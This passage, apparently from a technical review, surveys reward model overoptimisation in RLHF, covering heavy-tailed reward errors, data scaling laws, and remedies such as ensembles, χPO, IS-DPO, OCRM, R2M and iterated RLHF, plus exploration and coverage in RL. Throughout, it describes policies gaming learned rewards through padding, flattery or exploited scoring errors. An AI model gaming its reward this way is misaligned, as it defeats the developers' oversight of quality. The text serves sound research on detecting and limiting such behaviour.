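With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the same gain in reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With the light tail, the divergence must stay at about 10 nats. More hopefully, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true quality rise indefinitely.

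They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found no clear sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 completions from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. A search for sequences that Starling would overrate found only very improbable ones. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed worse cases.

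Heavy tails are therefore a risk for future rewards, but they probably did not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones, but they think it more likely that the errors depended on quality. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm if they are larger for mediocre completions, because the highest scores then go mostly to mediocre completions with large positive errors.

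A bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but policies can still overoptimise it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubric scores, which cannot exceed 100%. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### How later work changed the laws

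The RL formula also describes training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that optimise only when the model is generating text. In that analysis, quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or fall before it rises, depending on the conditions. A team that sees an early decline therefore can't tell from the score alone whether quality will recover.

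Raychev and colleagues tested generative reward models. They trained a gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by votes, used it to label training data for smaller judges, and trained policies on the smaller judges' preferences with online DPO. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before its verdict, the gold judge's rating of the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130. The rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and those of two smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps. These results may not contradict the earlier finding that policy size barely affects the peak, because that finding was based on distance in KL divergence, not training steps.

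The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, yet policies trained on them lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training. Policies trained on judges that gave only a verdict lost an average of 60, and peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain these differences. A check with another AI judge was inconclusive, with policies trained on verdict-only judges winning 42 of 80 comparisons.

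The clearest addition to the laws concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of completions relevant to a given prompt. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log n) above average. A budget of K nats allows the policy to choose roughly the best of e^K completions, but M comparisons provide information about at most 2M. Once K passes about log(pM), the data cannot justify moving the policy any further.

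If p is 0.01, for example, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget to 11.0 nats but increase the maximum gain by only 12%. Collecting more of the same data therefore allows more optimisation, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of three sizes, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse. They used best-of-n and reweighted stored completions instead of training a policy, so it remains untested whether the peak in RL moves with data in the same way.

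## Methods that limit reward overoptimisation

With more comparisons, quality peaks later in training, but a developer who wants to stop at the peak still has to find it. A real training run has no gold reward with which to locate the peak, and asking people to judge every checkpoint is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried methods meant to delay or reduce the decline after the peak, many of which come from offline RL. They have tested these methods with learned preference rewards rather than verifiable ones.

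### Scoring completions pessimistically

Offline RL algorithms often use pessimism, which means that when the data leave an action's value uncertain, they use an estimate near the low end of the plausible range. An ordinary reward model gives a score with no estimate of its uncertainty, but developers can get one by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores differ.

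Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ into one reward:

mean: R = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

variance penalty: R = mean − λ · variance

The table applies them to three invented answers to the same prompt, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
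|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.2 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 0.4 | 3.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Padded, overrated by all | 0.4 | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A single large error raises the second answer's mean reward above the sound answer's. Taking the worst case or penalising variance ranks the sound answer above the second. But every method gives the padded answer the highest reward, because all three models reward length and so give that answer similar scores.

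The scores also need a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry reward models lack. If one model's scores were all 3 points lower than the others', the worst case would nearly always come from that model.

Coste and colleagues used the simulated set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

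With best-of-n sampling, using the worst case or the variance penalty led to no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. Using the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model with clean labels, and 70 to 75% higher with noisy ones. A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is set, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence than these figures.

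PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The ensemble still helped when the reward models were larger or were trained on more data.

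### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

The padded answer in the table illustrates a problem that *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found in practice. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, both in RL and when choosing among finished completions. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with different seeds generalised better than those whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, as in the work of Coste and colleagues. Members that share a pretrained network probably also share mistakes, which fine-tuning on the same comparisons does little to remove. However, pretraining several networks takes far more compute than fine-tuning one network several times, and even the separately pretrained ensembles did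 not eliminate reward hacking.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. Scoring each completion with five separate reward models takes five times the computation of scoring it with one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with three final scoring layers, or heads, so most of the computation happens only once. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, and the three-headed model largely prevented the fall.

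Heads that share almost all of the network can disagree only about how to score the same internal representation. If the shared network does not distinguish a padded answer from a thorough one, no head can. A survey of this work in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions throughout the network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the heads. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one. This takes no more computing resources to run than a single model, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

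### Penalising large probability ratios

Another way to be cautious is to penalise movement away from the reference model more strongly. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the policy writes a completion than the reference model does. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

Huang and colleagues proposed a version of DPO, called χPO, that combines the two penalties. If the chi-squared term has half the weight of the KL term, the closed-form solution changes from an implied reward of β log(ratio) to one of

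β ( ratio + log(ratio) )

where "ratio" means π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). As in DPO, there is also a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Developers can therefore use almost the same loss as before.

In the earlier example of a flawed reward, a KL coefficient of 0.02 leads the policy to write the worst completion, C, 86% of the time, with an average quality of 0.47. Adding the chi-squared term at the same coefficient reduces C to 11% and raises average quality to 0.84. The best average quality possible with the KL penalty alone, at any coefficient, is about 0.82. The stronger penalty still needs a large enough coefficient. At 0.002, the policy writes C 90% of the time.

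The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a policy can gain from a reward model's mistakes. Let e(y) be the error in the score of completion y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average of e under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(average of e² under π₀)

The last factor measures the reward model's errors on the reference model's own completions, where preference data is usually plentiful. In the example, the bound is 0.34 for the policy with only the KL penalty and 0.08 for the one with both. The actual errors are 0.34 and 0.05.

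KL divergence gives no comparable protection against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, exploiting an error of 1,000,000 took less KL divergence than exploiting an error of 1,000, because the policy needed the larger error so rarely. Chi-squared divergence reverses the order, at about 100 million for the larger error and about 100,000 for the smaller.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO builds on this kind of control. If the network can represent the best policy under the penalty, then with enough comparisons χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Song and colleagues showed that ordinary DPO also needs the data to cover everything the trained policy might write, but χPO does not. Because the guarantee is only relative to policies the data covers, it does not ensure that χPO will find good completions that the reference model almost never writes.

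### Importance weights for stored pairs

Nguyen and colleagues tested χPO against their own remedy, which changes how much each stored pair counts. It is meant to restore the restraint that DPO loses as the policy moves away from its starting point. They use importance sampling, and multiply each pair's loss by

w = ( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) · ( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) )

A pair counts for a quarter as much if the policy has become half as likely to write each of its two completions, and nine times as much if the policy has become three times as likely to write each one. A few pairs with very large weights could dominate an update, so the method caps the weight, and a moderate cap worked best.

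The IS-DPO experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using preference labels from a gold reward model. With the KL regularisation coefficient β set to 0.01, most of the earlier methods reached their best win rate after training on 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. χPO and IS-DPO, the importance-weighted method, did not overoptimise. IS-DPO's KL divergence from the reference model levelled off at about 30 nats, although no stopping point had been set.

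Training stopped because the pairs' weights fell. DPO often makes both completions in a pair less likely, which lowers the pair's weight. If each token in two 100-token completions becomes 3% less likely, the weight falls to about 0.002. As training continues, more pairs stop having any real effect. This is convenient, but it depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, not on whether quality has begun to fall, so with a different dataset training could stop too early or too late.

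The two methods had a less consistent advantage on other tasks. For dialogue, Nguyen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's human comparisons and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with the ones people had preferred. For the two public benchmarks, they trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Win rate (%), dialogue | Win rate (%), AlpacaEval 2 | Score out of 10, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
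| DPO with a length penalty | 58.0 | 3.7 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

χPO was best on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than DPO on the other two tests. A strong penalty can also hold back useful changes, and one setting of β may not suit both methods. The dialogue column also contains a warning about using a reward model as the judge. By that measure, DPO with a length penalty beat ordinary DPO by 83.9% to 81.8%, whereas GPT-4 put it 13 points behind.

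### Limiting each reward separately

Some developers combine several reward models, such as one for relevance and one for politeness. Each score may be a good guide to response quality only up to a certain level. Above that level, a higher politeness score could come from empty compliments, but a weighted sum with fixed weights still rewards the increase.

Constrained RL maximises one quantity while keeping others within set limits. Moskovitz and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2023. They looked for the level at which each reward stops tracking quality, then kept the policy from exceeding it. Training replaces fixed reward weights with Lagrange multipliers, which change according to how far each score is from its limit.

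Suppose the limit for politeness is 0.8 and the weight on politeness changes by half the difference between the limit and the policy's average. If the average is 0.6, the weight rises by 0.1. If the average is 0.9, the weight falls by 0.05. The weight can eventually become negative, so that further politeness lowers the total reward.

The limits are hard to find because this requires an independent measure of quality during training. A team with a reliable measure that is easy to run could use it to stop training at the right time. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlations between the rewards affect where the limits lie, so a limit measured for one reward alone may be wrong once training combines several.

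### Retraining the reward model on old comparisons

All of these methods keep the policy from writing completions that the reward model scores unreliably. The alternative is to improve the reward model on the completions the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels in Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). They give each old comparison the same kind of importance weight as IS-DPO, but use it to retrain the reward model, so that comparisons between completions the current policy is likely to write count for more.

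With unlimited data and exact weights, the retrained model would have the lowest loss that its network can achieve on the current policy's completions. For limited data, Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight and typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping the bound the same would therefore take about a million times as much data if the largest weight were 1,000 instead of 1. For long texts, the weights can be far larger than 1,000.

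In the language model experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, into 1.05. This makes training stable but gives all the comparisons nearly equal weights, so the retrained reward model is not very different from one trained in the ordinary way.

OCRM nevertheless did better than PPO. It trains the policy in stages of 100,000 samples and retrains the reward model between stages. The 8-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Over three seeds with Pythia-1B, PPO's summaries beat the references 62.9% of the time, and those from OCRM with three stages did so 73.6% of the time. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 80.5% and 89.6%. On short chat requests, the gains were only about three points for both models.

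After each stage, OCRM also resets PPO's value network and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these two changes separately, with one run each.

| Version | Win rate (%), summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with value network resets | 60.0 |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5 |
| OCRM, reward model retrained once | 68.6 |
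| OCRM, reward model retrained twice | 71.7 |

The moving reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over PPO. It lets the policy move further from its starting point. Lowering β also allows this but did not work as well, which fits the earlier finding that resetting the reference model led to a higher true reward than weakening the penalty.

The remaining four points could come from the importance weights, but the comparison doesn't include retraining the reward model with equal weights. A newly trained reward model has somewhat different random errors from the old one, so replacing it may be enough to stop the policy from exploiting the same flaw throughout training. Given how little the weights varied, this plausibly explains at least part of the gain.

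### Using the policy's internal state

Retraining a large reward model after every policy update would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which updates only a small part of the reward model at every step. R2M also gives the reward model information beyond the text of the completion.

The policy computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token of a completion it writes. These hidden states contain some information about quality. In deep layers, completions with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than completions with different labels. R2M passes the last layer's hidden states to the reward model, where an attention layer selects from them and adds the result to the reward model's own representation of the text. The policy's hidden states have little weight at first and more later.

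After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring completions for each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains the reward model's attention layer and scoring head on the pair. The rest of the reward model stays fixed. A second loss is meant to widen the gaps when a group's scores are nearly equal. But it standardises the scores first, so multiplying every gap by ten leaves the loss unchanged. It favours one completion scoring well above the rest, which may amplify noise when the completions are equally good.

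Adding R2M to RLOO training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. R2M also raised a Pythia policy's win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. The Llama policy gave shorter answers than it did with ordinary RLOO, so a preference for long answers does not explain its higher win rate.

Two further tests show that the added part needs training. Leaving it untrained lowered the AlpacaEval score to 24.4%, below ordinary RLOO, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. The trained reward model was also more accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, at 78.6% against 72.3% for the original.

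R2M's obvious weakness is that its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives its highest score to a padded answer, the update strengthens its preference for padding. Updating the scoring head this way without the hidden states helped on dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. The hidden states appear to prevent this, but they are not guaranteed to when the policy has learned to exploit an error. The experiments found better final policies but didn't track a gold reward through training, so it is unclear whether R2M prevents the usual decline in that reward or only delays it.

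### Collecting fresh preferences in rounds

New human judgements can correct errors that reweighting cannot reveal. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the pipeline with comparisons of the latest policy's completions, as InstructGPT's developers suggested. The practice became common in industry before anyone had carefully studied how it affects overoptimisation.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. They varied three parts of the procedure, mostly with eight random seeds for each version:

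- The reward model could learn from the latest comparisons, from all the comparisons so far, or from a fixed-size sample of them.
- The policy could train on the latest reward model, on an ensemble of all the rounds' reward models, or on one model with their averaged weights.
- Each round could start from the original supervised policy, from the latest policy, or from a mixture of earlier weights.

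Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold model. No version eliminated it, and for most versions the gains diminished after three rounds.

Keeping all the comparisons worked much better than the other ways of handling data, possibly in part because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the reward model had comparisons for 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A company with hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less from keeping old ones. But old comparisons also train the reward model to penalise earlier habits that people disliked, which helps whatever the size of the dataset.

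Restarting each round from the supervised policy was the most reliable choice. If a policy learned to exploit the reward model in the first round, later rounds that continued from it often failed to correct this behaviour. Restarting removes the behaviour but also discards everything useful the policy had learned, which limits how far the policy can improve. Mixing the old and new weights was a compromise, but it did not reliably correct the exploitation.

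### When retraining reinforces the errors

Retraining on new data is meant to correct the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can instead strengthen the errors that the policy is exploiting, which they call alignment collapse. This happens because the policy determines what data the next reward model learns from, and a policy that exploits an error fills that data with the resulting completions.

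When RLHF repeatedly retrains the reward model on new human ratings, the process can be analysed as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. If the reward model gives a completion a score of 3 when it is worth only 1, people will mark it down and the next reward model will score it lower. PPO and similar algorithms ignore this response. They treat the reward model as fixed and optimise for the score of 3. The full gradient is the usual policy gradient plus a steering term for the policy's effect on the next reward model, which ordinary RLHF leaves out.

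Gauthier and colleagues restore an approximate version of it. For a reward model r trained to match the true value U directly, the correction to a completion's reward is proportional to

−( r(y) − U(y) ) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the reward of overrated completions and raises that of underrated ones. It is largest where a training step would change the score most.

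U is unknown in practice, so they also propose a lookahead version that estimates the correction from the last two reward models. Suppose the previous model gave a completion 3.0 and the current one gives it 2.4. The fall of 0.6 suggests that the completion was overrated and that its score may fall further. A coefficient of 0.5 lowers its reward by another 0.3, to 2.1, so it now ranks below a completion that scored 2.2 both times.

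With the exact steering term, a policy that can predict its effect on the reward model can also gain by making the next reward model give higher scores. The practical versions avoid much of this problem by accounting only for how a completion affects its own score.

Collapse appeared clearly in a small simulation. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. With ordinary training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it and stayed. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger one greatly improved ordinary training. The reward model was trained on only the 50 most recent samples, with five new ones added each round, so none was more than ten rounds old. Wolf and colleagues' best version kept all its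 data, which may be one reason they saw steady improvement instead of collapse.

The language model experiment is weaker evidence. It used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and retrained only the final layer of the reward model, which limited how much retraining could correct it. Another Llama model of the same size acted as a simulated judge and supplied the preferences. After 500 iterations, Qwen3.5-9B compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version that used the true preferences to calculate the correction beat ordinary iterated RLHF by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. But it had extra information, since it could consult the simulated judge whenever it chose a completion. The lookahead version, which could not, won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

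These results are stronger evidence for the correction than for collapse being common in language models, because a comparison of final answers does not show whether the ordinary policy became worse over successive rounds. For a team already running iterated RLHF, the easier precautions are to keep old comparisons and use a reward model with enough capacity.

### Which remedies people have judged

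Some of these experiments used human judgements as training data, but none of the results in the table comes from people comparing the trained policies' answers.

| Remedy | Source of the preferences | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five reward models | Gold reward model | Same gold model |
| One reward model with three heads | Gold reward model | Same gold model |
| χPO and IS-DPO, summaries | Gold reward model | Same gold model |
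| χPO and IS-DPO, dialogue | People | GPT-4 and a reward model |
| OCRM | Gold reward model, or GPT-4.1 nano | Same model that supplied the preferences |
| R2M | Its own reward scores during RL | Mainly AI judges on public benchmarks |
| Iterated RLHF | Gold reward model | Same gold model |
| Steering correction | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3.5-9B |

The lack of human tests matters most for ensembles, because a gold reward model may share the errors common to all the ensemble's members. In the three-headed experiment, the trained model and the gold model both came from the OPT family.

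OCRM also improved the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences and judged the answers, so its results do not depend on one type of judge. IS-DPO's dialogue result comes closest to a human test, because people supplied the preferences and a different judge compared the answers.

A direct test would not need many human judgements. A team needs about 800 comparisons to distinguish a true win rate of 55% from an even split, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge labelled more than that in a single round. Testing whether a remedy prevents a decline would take several sets of this size, collected at different points in training, but still far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons that developers use to train a reward model.

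## Finding completions the model does not yet produce

A policy that stays close to its training data is less likely to exploit a reward model's errors, but also less likely to find answers better than the ones it already writes. Finding better answers takes exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain. RLHF can use exploration in two places. When training the policy, developers can sample completions that it rarely writes, so that the algorithm can reinforce the good ones. When collecting preferences, they can send human judges the pairs of completions whose comparison would most improve the reward model. Lambert complained in 2023 that nothing in RLHF rewards a policy for novelty, and much of the research since then has been aimed at changing that.

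### How coverage limits what RL can learn

If the starting model writes a good completion with probability p (its coverage), it needs 1/p samples on average to produce its first success.

| Probability of success | Average samples to first success | Samples for a 95% chance of a success | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29 | 85 | 43% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 598 | 7.7% |
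| One in a million | 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 0.0016% |

If each completion has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and groups of 16 would sample 62,500 groups on average before one provided a training signal. Each success makes the next more likely, so training can show no progress for a long time and then improve quickly.

With a learned reward, training nearly always has something to reinforce, but it can only reinforce completions the policy samples. If the comparison data includes no completions of the best kind, the reward model may not score one highly even when the policy samples it.

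### Raising and suppressing a behaviour before training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues changed models' coverage before RL to see how this affected learning. The target behaviour was writing an exact film quotation that compares life to a box of chocolates. They made two versions of each of four Qwen models. They fine-tuned one on a mixture of 20% the target and 80% other film quotations to make the target more likely, and trained the other to make it less likely.

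They then ran RL with a sparse reward. A completion earned 1 if it contained the exact quotation, minus up to half for extra text, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before and after RL.

| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
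| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Whether a model sometimes produced the quotation before training mattered more than its size. The largest unmodified model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps, and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues say the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but it ended at 10%, about 20 times its starting rate.

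They next tried a dense reward, which gives partial credit for getting close. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn the completion into the target, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. If the target were "box of chocolates", which has 17 characters, "bag of chocolates" would need two changes and score 0.88. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, but models that started at 0.00% still learned nothing. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with raised coverage reproduced the exact quotation less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, because a near miss gets almost as much reward as a perfect copy.

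The second task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two straight lines, which contain 67 and 51 such pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and counting (0, 0) twice gives 118, a natural mistake. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five steps. Later steps earned more, and all five together earned 0.6. The correct answer earned 1, and 118 earned 0.6.

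Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before RL. The sparse reward raised this to 10.2% and the dense reward to 92.2%. Some of the new solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution used to raise coverage. The suppressed version never gave the right answer under either reward, but with the dense reward its average score rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five steps or answering 118. The model had therefore probably relearned most of the solution while still avoiding the number 117.

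These are small, controlled tasks with verifiable rewards. The dense mathematics reward also relied on knowing the steps of one particular solution, and a developer who wants a model to write better condolence letters has no such steps to reward.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

Clay and colleagues present their results as evidence against the popular view that RLVR mostly makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports that view with a large set of experiments. These experiments measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

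Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each, the base model solves 11% of the problems on average and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model solves about 96% and the trained model only 50%, because it never solves B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart. Six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results, and all fell well short of making the base model's occasional successes reliable. Distillation, which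 trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did increase the range of problems the trained model could solve.

A model can reach a correct number by luck when it has many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 of these problems, with at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Luck therefore doesn't explain the base model's success on these problems. The study's base models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers leave open whether longer training or interaction over several turns would produce new abilities.

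The results on dense rewards contradict this view less than they seem to. A model that solves a problem in 3.9% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@k measure it already had the ability. Even at 0.48%, it has a 71% chance in 256 attempts. The dense reward made rare behaviour common much more efficiently than the sparse one, but it did not produce a success from any model that started at 0.00%.

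Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified setting in which only the model's final layer learns and each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens, with k options for each token. If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, the number of reward checks needed to make the model reliable grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. A model that only guesses has α = 1/k^N, so with 10 options and 20 tokens it would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find the answer once. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns only from the final outcome can avoid this exponential growth in N.

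A process reward, which checks the answer after every token, removes the barrier. Guessing each token correctly takes 10 attempts on average, so guessing all 20 takes about 200. Opening a combination lock is similarly easy if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit. The proof assumes that the check is correct at every token. Real tasks also usually have many acceptable answers, which makes the first success easier to find.

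In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether RL adds abilities depends on what the base model can already do. The experiments used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation separately but never practised combining them. They performed single operations almost perfectly, yet solved none of 150 held-out problems that required two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each.

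GRPO did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised the Gemma model's success rate to 48%. According to the training logs, the difference arose because Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before RL, and those few successes were enough for it to start learning.

A small amount of teaching could supply the missing successes. After fine-tuning on 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of problems on the first attempt and 18% within 64 attempts. RL then raised these figures to 45% and 48%. The gain at 64 attempts means RL widened the range of problems the model could solve in a realistic number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues saw that range shrink. When the model already solved 75% of problems on the first attempt before RL, RL mainly made it more reliable.

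All of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards. It suggests that before starting RL, a developer should check how often the model succeeds on the training prompts, and add demonstrations if it never does. For preference training, the equivalent would be to sample many completions and check whether people like any of them much more than the usual ones.

### Choosing which completions people compare

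Most preference data comes from passive exploration, in which a person compares two completions sampled from the policy. Many of these comparisons improve the reward model little, because the completions are nearly identical or the reward model can already predict the person's choice. Active exploration uses the current reward model to choose more useful pairs.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues attached ten small scoring networks, or heads, to Gemini Nano, a small Google model. They used disagreement among the heads to decide what to request feedback on, whereas pessimistic training uses it to lower a completion's reward.

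They compared two ways of doing this. Infomax chooses the pair for which the heads' predictions of which completion a person would prefer differ most. Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its highest-scoring completion, then repeats this with other heads until it has a different completion to compare with the first. The example below shows how the choices can differ when there are only two heads.

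| Completion | Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | −1.0 |

One head gives A a 62% chance of beating B, and the other gives it 38%. Their estimates for C beating D differ more, at 12% and 88%, so infomax would select C and D for comparison. Both heads already score C and D below A and B, so comparing them would not help find the best completion. Double Thompson sampling would select A and B.

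In the experiments, each method chose from 100 completions per prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choices, with enough randomness that it gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000.

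A method that favoured high-scoring completions but ignored uncertainty did worse than double Thompson sampling. On one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons, the reward model trained without uncertainty estimates favoured the second answer. The reward model trained with double Thompson sampling had also favoured the second answer at times, but its range of uncertainty still included a preference for the first, which it eventually came to favour.

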